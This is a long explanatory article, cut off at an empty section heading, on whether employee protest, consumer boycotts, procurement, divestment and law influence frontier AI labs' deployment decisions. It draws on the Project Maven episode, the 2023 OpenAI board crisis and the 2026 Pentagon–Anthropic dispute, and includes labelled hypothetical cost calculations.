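# Do staff, customers and institutions change how frontier AI labs deploy their models?

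## What labs decide, and who tries to influence them

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its research arm, Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI are the usual examples. They decide which models to sell, who may buy them and what buyers may do with them. Many others have tried to influence these decisions. Staff have signed protest letters and resigned, users have cancelled subscriptions, universities have argued over what to buy and which shares to hold, and governments have passed laws and issued orders. The best-known early case is Project Maven, a US military programme that Google left after thousands of its employees objected in 2018. By 2026 the labs faced a consumer boycott, a union drive and protests over new military contracts.

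People who follow the industry disagree about whether pressure from staff, customers and institutions changes what the labs do. The cases are easy to misread without first knowing what a lab sells and who could penalize it for a decision.

### What a lab sells, and through whom

A lab mostly sells the use of its model. The model stays on computers that the lab owns or rents, and customers pay to send it text, images or code and receive a response. Customers reach the model through five channels.

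Consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude are free or cost a monthly fee. The investment site inter.capital lists Claude's paid plans at $20 to $200 a month. Business subscriptions give a company's staff the same kind of app, with controls for the employer. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, and the lab charges by the token, a fragment of a word. Cloud resellers, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer a lab's models alongside their own computing services and bill the customer themselves. Government contracts cover sales to ministries, agencies and armed forces, directly or through a reseller, often on individually negotiated terms.

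The best figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its public share sale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) put the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier. The revenue came from metered use and subscriptions, with none from advertising. In 2025, Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026). If every subscriber had left that year, Anthropic would have lost about 17% of its revenue. Losing consumers would hurt OpenAI more. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue, as 吕 reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026), but a large share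 still comes from consumers.

Sales through cloud companies, which resell Anthropic's models, rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, and the cloud companies keep about 16 cents of each dollar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share at 48% for the first half of 2026. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it, which gives them many ways to put pressure on the company. A lab's limits on use also have to apply to sales through resellers, or a customer the lab turned away may buy access from a reseller instead.

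Individual customers can also matter, though less than they did. McEachran noted in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that two unnamed buyers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, while in 2026 no customer supplied more than 10% and the top five together supplied about 25%. Most large customers have no long-term contract and are contractually free to cut their spending at any time, 龙 reported.

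### Deployment choices

A deployment choice is a lab's decision about whether, when, to whom and under what limits it makes a model available. A lab can release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, or withdraw from a deployment, as Google did when it announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract.

A lab can refuse a customer. Anthropic sells only in the countries and regions it lists, so a school elsewhere cannot sign up. A lab can also forbid a use while keeping the customer. Anthropic's contract for schools bars them from processing student data with its services unless they have the legal authority to share those data with the company. And a lab can change a safeguard. Character.AI, a chatbot company that is not itself a frontier lab, introduced age verification while it faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner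 and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes, including this one.

Labs limit the use of their models in two ways that people often confuse. A usage policy is the developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. A technical safeguard is a control that the developer builds into the model or the service, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks them. A rule against designing weapons does not by itself stop a model from answering a question about weapons, but a filter might, even if the customer has never read the rule. A lab can change either one without changing the other, so a campaign that wins a new sentence in the usage policy may not have changed how the product behaves.

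Most large labs also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what protections must be in place before release. Unlike a usage policy, which binds the customer, a safety framework is the lab's promise about its own conduct, and the lab can usually rewrite it.

### The levers

People who object to an organisation can leave it, for example by resigning, or stay and complain, for example by petition. The standard terms for these options, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Complaints often get heard because of the threat of exit.

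Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied this to AI researchers, with a notion of bargaining power from labour economics: how much one side can make the other pay for a refusal, and how well it can bear the cost of deadlock itself. The same yardstick fits customers, investors and governments. Each lever is a way of imposing a cost:

- Staff protest and resignation: the lab loses people who are hard to replace, and may put off the recruits it wants next.
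- Consumer boycott: users stop paying or take their custom to a rival, and the publicity may carry others with them.
- Procurement terms, the conditions a business or public body sets before it will buy: a lab that will not meet them loses the sale.
- Divestment, which means selling, or refusing to buy, shares in a company because of what it does: if enough investors join in, the share price falls and new money costs the company more.
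- Binding rules, meaning laws, regulations or government orders that carry a penalty for breach: a lab that disobeys faces a fine, a ban or a court.

Of the five groups, staff have received the most favourable coverage. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising AI researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply, a notable admission from an employer. But his advice describes the labour market of the 2010s and applies only to staff whom a lab would struggle to replace. Belfield also thought public opinion would help staff, since large technology firms generally sold to consumers and so had more to lose from bad publicity. That part of the argument is weaker for a lab that now earns most of its money from other businesses.

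Divestment from the specialised labs has only just become possible for ordinary investors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, while OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic listed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). After raising that much, it has little immediate need for more investors.

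Shareholders who would rather influence a company than sell their shares will have little success at Anthropic either. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Employees receive shares that let them vote on only a few matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct. Critics can appeal to that duty, but it does not give them voting rights.

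Governments can influence labs both as customers and as regulators. One US power falls between these roles. The government can designate a supplier a supply chain risk, which means it has found that the supplier endangers national security. The designation restricts the use of the supplier's products in military systems and by defence contractors. Any customer who dislikes a lab's terms can stop buying from it, but a government with this power can also restrict defence contractors' use of the lab's products.

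### Pressure for fewer limits

Customers often want labs to be less cautious. A security company may want a model that writes attack code so that it can test its own defences, and a novelist may want one that refuses less.

Governments have gone furthest in using contracts to limit developers' control over deployment. An any-lawful-use clause lets the buyer use a model for every purpose the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 centred on the limits in such a policy. Pi and colleagues note that Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government prevents the company from withdrawing its services.

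Influencing a lab's deployment choices is separate from making its models safer. A ministry that persuades a lab to remove a filter has influenced deployment as much as petitioners who persuade a lab to add one, so the cases have to include both.

### How to tell whether pressure worked

A protest happens, a company changes course, and the protesters claim a win. Sometimes they are right. Checking takes five questions, and the same five apply to every case here:

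1. Was the change what the protesters asked for?
2. Did it follow the pressure, or had the company already decided?
3. What else could explain it?
4. How deep did it go?
5. Did it last?

The research gives good reason to ask all five. Pi and colleagues found that success across their 43 disputes was "often partial, reversible, or limited in scope". Some organisations kept the system but made exceptions for the individuals who complained, while others appealed against a fine and carried on in the meantime. In one case, people in Idaho challenged the formula the state used to set their budgets under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. In 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement, which would have looked like a complete victory at the time, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had still not fully put it into practice.

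The same study suggests that an organisation's own calculations, and whether it has an alternative ready, can matter at least as much as the size or visibility of a protest. Britain dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers in the same year that students protested against it, and it had another grading method available. Well-organised coalitions got much less when their demands went against an organisation's central interests and the harm still lay in the future. These cases help show what to look for, but they can't provide a success rate, because they were chosen for variety from disputes that had become public. Few of them concern frontier labs.

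Depth and durability are the measures for the last two questions. Depth is how far a change reached: words, contract terms, technical safeguards or the sale itself.

| Depth | What changes | What an outsider can check | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | A statement, a set of principles or a usage policy | The published text | The lab edits the page |
| Contract terms | What a particular buyer may do | Often little, since many contracts are confidential | The parties amend or replace the contract |
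| Technical safeguards | What the model or service will do | Its behaviour, for anyone with access to the same version | The lab updates the model, or makes an exception for one customer |
| The sale itself | Whether a buyer gets the model at all | Announcements and public spending records | The lab signs again, or sells through a reseller |

The order is rough, because a contract term with a real penalty can constrain a lab more than a filter that its engineers can quickly switch off. Durability is how long the change lasted, from the day it took effect until the lab reversed it, or until December 2026 if it is still in place.

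An invented case shows why the middle questions matter. Suppose a lab called Larkfield sells an image-recognition model to a border agency for $4 million a year. In March, 900 employees sign a letter asking management to end the contract and promise never to sell to border agencies again. In April, Larkfield announces that it will let the contract lapse in June. Journalists and the employees who signed the letter credit it for the decision.

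The newspapers did not have all the facts. In January the agency had asked for a version it could run on its own servers, which Larkfield does not make, and a rival had offered to supply one at half the price. In February Larkfield's sales team took the renewal out of its forecast. The letter came before the announcement, but the contract would very probably have ended in June even without the letter.

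On the five questions, the staff got one of the two things they asked for, because the contract ended but the lab never made the promise. The announcement followed the letter, but the lost bid explains the end of the contract without the letter. Although the change was as deep as possible, since it ended the sale itself, we can learn almost nothing from it about the staff's power. If the agency buys the same model through a cloud reseller in November, the change will have lasted only five months.

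The letter would be the best available explanation if the February forecast had listed the renewal as certain and the agency had been satisfied with the product and the price. That explanation would be stronger still if a second lab, with the same customer and no protest, had renewed.

Public records make it look as if protests ended contracts that were finished anyway, but they will also leave out some of the influence that staff and customers have. After a spring like that one, Larkfield's managers might quietly turn down the next border agency that approaches them, and nobody outside the company would know.

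## The case that staff and customers can move the labs

Most people who think that staff and customers can change a company start from Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which sets out two responses: exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). A customer who cancels costs the company money, but the managers may never learn the reason, while one who complains tells them the exact reason but costs the company almost nothing. The two responses work best together, and loyalty keeps people around long enough to complain before they leave.

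Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave. When someone resigns from a lab over a weapons contract, the lab loses a researcher, but its next internal argument will have one fewer dissenter. Staff therefore have the most influence when many of them could easily leave but haven't yet.

### Why AI researchers had bargaining power

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI researchers were in this position, for two reasons: they shared a culture and they were scarce.

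AI researchers' shared culture made them easy to organise. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who agree on how their field works and what policy should aim for. A standard example is the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty on missile defences. AI researchers in the 2010s went to the same few conferences, posted their papers on the same free sites and were used to running things themselves. In April 2018, 50 signatories pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The signatories were few, but a research university depends on collaboration with people like them. However, they won only a statement, and KAIST may never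 have planned to build the weapons.

To judge what scarcity was worth, Belfield took five economic factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who wrote in 2010 about the relative power of employers and unions. Four of the five favoured AI staff:

1. The product. Online services need constant maintenance and nobody can stockpile them, so a technology company can't sit out a dispute by selling from a warehouse.
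2. The structure of bargaining. This was the factor that favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they had left.
3. The technology of production. The work needed rare skills, and a company could not carry on with a skeleton crew.
4. Economic conditions. Employers wanted more specialists than they could find. People with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares.
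5. Commitment to collective action. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

The fourth factor is the most important to the argument and the least certain. Belfield cites estimates of the world's AI talent that range from 22,400 to 300,000 people. He expected the supply to grow as governments paid for more doctorates, and left open whether demand would grow faster. The other favourable factors could weaken too. Labs that moved from research to routine engineering would need fewer rare skills, and recruits from outside the small conference world might feel less bound to act together. Even in 2020, only a minority of the workforce had this power. Researchers with doctorates in machine learning had plenty of it, while contractors paid by the task to label data had almost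 none.

Belfield's record of results is also mixed. It includes Google's decision to leave Project Maven, the best example for this side. The largest protest on the list came in November 2018, when 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, so Google could no longer keep their disputes out of court. That was a real gain, but it did not affect what Google sold or to whom.

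Reis (2025) builds on Belfield's argument in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, adding that states gain power from having large technology companies and so have a motive to rely on these companies when they should restrain them. Reis concludes that some of the restraint will have to come from the people who build the systems. If Reis is right about governments, pressure from staff is more valuable but no more likely to succeed. Reis also concedes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years.

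### Customers, campaigners and the press

People outside a company have no labour to withdraw, but they can campaign against it. In *Private Politics* (2001), the economist David Baron used the term "private politics" for conflict between activists and a firm that the two sides settle without relying on the law. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* breaks a campaign into three parts: a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a threat of harm if the company refuses. Campaigners tend to neglect the reward, but a company has no reason to give way if it expects the same criticism either way.

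Greenpeace's campaign against Shell in 1995 shows how well private politics can work. Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in deep water. Greenpeace activists occupied it with nine journalists, and German television covered the three-week occupation extensively. German drivers then began to avoid Shell's petrol stations. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) reports that sales fell by 20% to 30%, and by as much as 40% in some areas. Shell abandoned the plan in June.

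Baron attributes the result partly to the choice of target. A driver could fill up at another company's pump for about the same price, and anyone could understand the complaint that Shell was dumping its rubbish in the sea. Companies that sell to other businesses are less exposed to boycotts. A chatbot subscription resembles petrol in that a user can switch to a rival in minutes, as some ChatGPT users did in 2026. A bank that has built its customer service around a lab's API can't switch so easily, and it has less reason to care what the public thinks of the lab. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it has more of this protection than OpenAI does.

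Shell's losses were also unusual. Brayden King, who studies protest at Northwestern University, says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. People keep buying what they are used to, including some who have publicly denounced the company. Many boycotters were never customers, and King gives the example of animal rights activists boycotting KFC.

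Yet companies do give in to boycotts. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) explains this by two kinds of harm. Market disruption makes it harder for a company to get or use money and other resources, and King measures it by the share price. Mediated disruption comes through third parties, mostly the press, who link the company to a problem the public had ignored. Press coverage can worry investors, and weaker evidence suggests that a falling share price can attract more coverage.

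King tested this on 133 American boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005. The results appear in the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011):

- About 25% of the boycotts won some concession.
- The target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement.
- If the boycott continued, the price fell by a further 0.7%, on average, for each day of national press coverage.
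- Boycotts of the most admired companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking.

A success rate of one in four is better than most people would guess, but it applies only to boycotts reported by at least one of five national newspapers. Baron thinks most boycotts would turn out to be failures if anyone could count them all. Part of the 0.7% fall in share price may also be due to the scandal that prompted the boycott, because a company that has done something scandalous will probably get more coverage and lose more of its value with or without a boycott.

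Baron argues that the threat of a campaign influences companies, even though many campaigns fail. American presidents veto few bills, but Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind. Similarly, companies change their policies early to avoid becoming a target, and those changes don't show up in a count of boycotts. The argument is sound, but it is also convenient for campaigners, since nobody can easily check how many decisions the fear of a campaign has altered.

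The size of a protest seems to matter much less than the press coverage it gets. King and Sarah Soule, then at Cornell University, examined protests against companies over a 28-year period and expected larger ones to do more damage to the share price. According to BYU, where King worked at the time, they found that neither a larger protest nor an added boycott increased the damage, but more press coverage did. This favours lab staff, who are few but whose protests make news. A well-known researcher who resigns and explains why on the front page may matter more to a lab than a thousand cancelled subscriptions.

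It is less clear whether the same mechanism works on frontier labs. The specialised labs had no public share price to fall until 2026, and OpenAI still has none. The press also covers these companies every day, usually with some criticism, so investors may learn little from one more protest. King found that a good reputation protects a company's share price at first but then brings heavier coverage. By 2017 King wondered whether boycotts had become so common that each one mattered less, and suggested that a company might do better to wait for the coverage to fade.

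Boycotts can also reduce a company's political support. McDonnell et al. found that boycotted firms won fewer government contracts, received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and had more of their political donations returned. Labs want all three kinds of favour, so boycotts could seriously threaten them. But this effect depends on officials wanting to distance themselves from the controversy, so a lab boycotted for selling to the Pentagon is unlikely to lose the Pentagon's business as a result.

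### The comparison with animal welfare campaigns

Some campaigners have borrowed their method from the animal welfare movement. The Midas Project, a nonprofit run by Tyler Johnston, uses public pressure to get AI companies to adopt stronger rules for themselves. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) announced its first campaign, against Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents. Johnston complained that Cognition had told the public almost nothing about whether or how it would check its product for risks. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Johnston has discussed using the tactics of animal rights watchdogs against AI companies.

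A typical animal welfare campaign picks one food company and asks for one specific change, such as buying only cage-free eggs. If the company agrees, the campaigners praise it in public. If it refuses, they pressure it until it agrees. Then they go to the next company, which has to explain why it can't do what its competitor has done. Campaigners have won commitments from many large food companies this way, without waiting for a law. The same approach could suit AI, where labs differ a good deal in how much testing they do and how much of it they publish.

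The comparison is weakest on cost. A restaurant chain can calculate the cost of switching to cage-free eggs, which is a somewhat higher price for one ingredient, and a moderate campaign can easily cost it more. A lab that agrees to delay a model for three months of testing does not know what the delay will cost, because a rival may release first and take its customers. If its managers believe that the leading lab will win an enormous market, almost no campaign could outweigh that risk. Competition also helps campaigners, because a lab in a close race has more to lose from distracted staff, bad publicity and a slow month of hiring. A small disruption may therefore hurt it more than it would hurt a restaurant chain. But a lab that believes a three-month delay would put it too far behind will probably put up with a lot of bad publicity before agreeing to one.

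Campaigners also need to ask for something definite. An inspector can see whether hens are in cages, but a lab can promise "adequate safety testing" without changing what it does, because the phrase could mean almost anything. A useful demand would specify the tests, the models they apply to, who runs them and what the lab must publish.

Johnston also warns that a lab that publishes a decent but inadequate safety policy may attract more criticism than it did when it had no policy. Executives who expect campaigners to quote them will say less about the dangers of their products. The most open companies then face the most pressure. Johnston suggests a "careful balance of carrots and sticks", and points to the press releases in which animal welfare groups congratulate companies for making a commitment.

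### When a company should give way

The bargaining argument comes down to a comparison. Leaving aside principle and future business, a company gives way when

expected departures × cost of replacing each person + profit on lost sales > profit on the contract

A hypothetical lab called Calder has a contract with a defence ministry. In a public letter, 400 of its engineers threaten to resign unless Calder drops the contract. Its managers have seen letters like this before and expect one in ten of the signatories to leave. Each departure would cost $1.5 million in recruitment, signing bonuses and delayed work, so 40 departures would cost $60 million. The managers also expect some users to cancel, at a cost of $15 million in profit. Keeping the contract would therefore cost Calder $75 million.

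| Profit on the contract | Expected departures | Cost of keeping it | Calder's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 40 | $75 million | Drop the contract |
| $200 million | 40 | $75 million | Keep it |
| $200 million | 200 | $315 million | Drop it |
| $1 billion | 200 | $315 million | Keep it |

With $30 million at stake, the engineers win easily. With $200 million at stake, the same letter from the same people fails, although nobody at Calder has changed their mind. The engineers can still win if they convince the managers that half the signers will leave, and 124 departures would be enough. At $1 billion, Calder would have to lose 657 people before giving way cost less than refusing, but only 400 signed.

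Lost sales hardly matter in any of these rows, though they would matter more at a company that depended on subscriptions. Apart from the size of the contract, the most important factor is how many employees the managers believe will actually leave. So a union, a strike fund or job offers from a rival can have more influence than another hundred signatures.

The sum leaves out some things that would strengthen the engineers' position. A lab known for ignoring its staff may find it harder to recruit for years. The harm from departures also grows faster than the number of people who leave. A lab can replace 40 engineers one at a time, but if nearly everyone leaves at once, it has no one left to run the models or train the replacements. On the other side, the sum omits the risk that a lab that drops one government contract will never be offered another.

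### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff made a threat on that scale after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had told them it had jobs for all of them. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Altman was still chief executive in December 2026.

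This is the clearest example of staff at a frontier lab gaining power by threatening to leave. The threat was credible because almost all of them had made it and a new employer was ready to take them. The episode also fits Belfield's third factor, since the board could not have run OpenAI without its staff. But besides the letter, the directors faced pressure from investors, who also wanted Altman back. Many employees had a financial reason to agree with the investors, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

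The staff asked for the return of a chief executive, not for OpenAI to delay a model, turn away a customer or add a safeguard. The directors they defeated were on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their job was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. Employees who wanted to stop a profitable military contract would have their managers and investors against them, and could not count on Microsoft to offer them all jobs.

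## The case that large buyers, competition and law matter more

Many people who follow the labs doubt that protest achieves much. They reason that if Calder's engineers won and the lab dropped its defence contract, the ministry would still want the software and a rival would probably sell it. Some of them think large buyers and competitors decide what labs sell and on what terms. Others think only a binding rule can hold a lab to a limit.

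Both groups draw on the same dispute. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that within 180 days the Pentagon's AI contracts include a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

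### A refused contract goes to a competitor

A week before the designation, Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that, if refused, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". Even Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, concedes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did.

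A buyer needs only one willing seller. If five labs could do the job and each has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

That sum depends on each lab deciding alone, but labs watch each other. Google followed OpenAI and xAI in accepting the Pentagon's terms, and by early May 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar ones. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google could therefore argue that it was hardly alone and that refusing would be risky. Refusals might spread in the same way. Turner thinks Google could perhaps have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier, but Google didn't try, so nobody knows whether that would have worked.

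Politicians apply the same reasoning to countries. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Replacing one lab's model with another's takes time, though, and the replacement may be worse. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The substitution argument also applies only to engineers who want to prevent the weapons, since one lab's refusal will rarely be enough to do that. Engineers who only want to keep their own work out of weapons succeed when their employer refuses, whatever xAI does next.

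Large buyers can also set terms for the whole market. The Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and its requirements can spread well beyond military systems. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) concluded that "in a regulatory vacuum, defense contracts speak the loudest." The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, has drafted a clause to stop AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies.

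The Pentagon's spending alone doesn't explain its power over Anthropic. Their 2025 agreement was capped at $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $50 million per half-year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and few companies would rewrite a policy for so little. The designation threatened far more because it could have forced defence contractors to drop Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that eight of the ten biggest US companies reportedly used its products.

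### A lab can take back its own promise

A voluntary pledge lasts only as long as a company's leaders want to keep it. Google removed its published bans on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025. Anthropic had pledged to stop training new models unless it could guarantee safety measures in advance, but it loosened that pledge on 24 February 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). That same week, Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use. A company can evidently keep one promise under heavy pressure while weakening another, so it is hard for outsiders to know which promises to rely on.

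The clearest argument about reversal is between Turner and Demis Hassabis. When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they got a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis later tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, and Google refused. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he came to prefer personal trust and taking part in decisions, partly because he expected a governance board to fail "when it came to the crunch".

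Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives, including company shares and friendships with colleagues. Turner also points out that Hassabis had his seat throughout the Pentagon negotiations, yet Google signed without any binding limits. Turner says that Andreas Kirsch, then still a researcher at Google DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in an essay called "Trust is not Governance".

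Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, as Turner admits, but even if he did, outsiders can't count on him to do it again. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that managers can't quietly dissolve, followed eventually by legislation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had already said more bluntly that the evidence shows "self-regulatory approaches don't work", according to the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*.

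### A lab can't see what happens on a classified network

Armed forces run classified work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet. A lab that supplies a model to such a network normally can't read the requests or the answers. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified work for this reason. They wrote that otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in The Next Web). "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organiser said in The Peninsula's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

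Anthropic had told a federal appeals court nearly the same thing a few days earlier. The company said it has no visibility into Claude, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of control, since it wanted to show that it could not sabotage a military operation. The Google employees had no such motive, but they described the problem in the same way.

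OpenAI says it will provide its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, keep control of the filters and have staff with security clearance monitor them. Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, calls this possibly the most meaningful protection available, because a filter can block a use before it happens, while a contract usually gives the supplier a remedy only afterwards. However, Hegseth's order told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. If a filter blocks something lawful, OpenAI and the Pentagon may disagree about whether OpenAI must remove it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Beatrice Nolan that Google, by contrast, must remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

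This objection is much stronger for classified work than for most of a lab's other business. The lab or its cloud partner usually runs the computers that handle ordinary customers' chatbot and API requests, so someone can check for abuse.

### What happens to staff when AI does their work

Belfield argued that staff had power because their skills were scarce and companies could not run without them. Both conditions could change as AI takes over research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". Some researchers at the labs already worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI does more of the model development, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

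The Calder example shows how this could happen. Its managers dropped a $30 million contract because they expected 40 departures at $1.5 million each, plus $15 million in lost sales. If AI systems cut the cost of each departure to $300,000, 40 departures would cost $12 million and the total would fall to $27 million. Calder would then keep the contract, even though the engineers were just as angry and just as many of them left.

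*AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, an essay from an investor's point of view, takes this argument furthest, predicting that labs will stop "appeasing the researchers who build the models" once most of the value comes from capital instead of labour. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* adds a loss that the Calder sum leaves out. Researchers notice wrongdoing, talk to people outside the company and sometimes go to journalists or the authorities. A lab that replaces them loses these informal checks, even if that was not its aim.

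Automation is only one possible reason for a decline. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had made organising harder after Maven by closing many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) offers opposing evidence from some of the same company's offices. It reports that managers worry a great deal about losing researchers and that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Its London office, with 1,200 employees, will soon vote on a union. Organisers there want to act before the company can claim that AI could replace them, so they take the threat of replacement seriously too.

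Staff power may also have become concentrated in fewer people. Turner judged that Google would ignore 100 ordinary engineers who resigned but might listen to ten stars, or even one. Automation could make those few people more valuable for a while, if the work left to humans is what AI does badly. This would help staff only if the stars were willing to use their power, and Turner could not find enough who were.

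### Why some lawyers want a statute

Tillipman describes the present American system as "regulation by contract". Each agreement binds only its parties, so a limit that one lab negotiates has no effect on the next supplier. Such limits are also hard to enforce against a government. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken a term usually has to keep working and claim money later. Many of the AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which are more flexible and fall outside the standard disputes law, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to end the agreement, but only after the use it objected to has happened.

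Rozenshtein objects mainly on democratic grounds. He sympathises with Anthropic's limits but does not think a chief executive should set military policy, just as Lockheed Martin should not sell an F-35 and then choose its missions. He asks readers to imagine a later president whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, a refusal that people who admire Anthropic's might not support. He thinks Congress should specify which systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the military must report to the public. He argues that only legislation would remain in place through changes of both supplier and president.

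Other proposals would change who must approve a use. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests that the executive should need congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis has asked for a US standards body for all frontier labs, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

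A law requiring every frontier lab to wait for testing would help with the competition problem, because no lab would fall behind another under the same law. Binding orders can also stop a sale outright. Schneier recounts in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that an export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its new Fable model for everyone.

The penalty still has to be large enough. A lab that cares only about money will break a rule if

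profit from the breach > chance of being caught × penalty

If a breach earns $50 million and the chance of being caught is one in ten, a fine below $500 million won't deter it. Secrecy lowers the chance of being caught, so it weakens laws as well as voluntary promises. Enforcing the law on a classified network would require inspectors with security clearance and the authority to inspect it.

### Objections to relying on law

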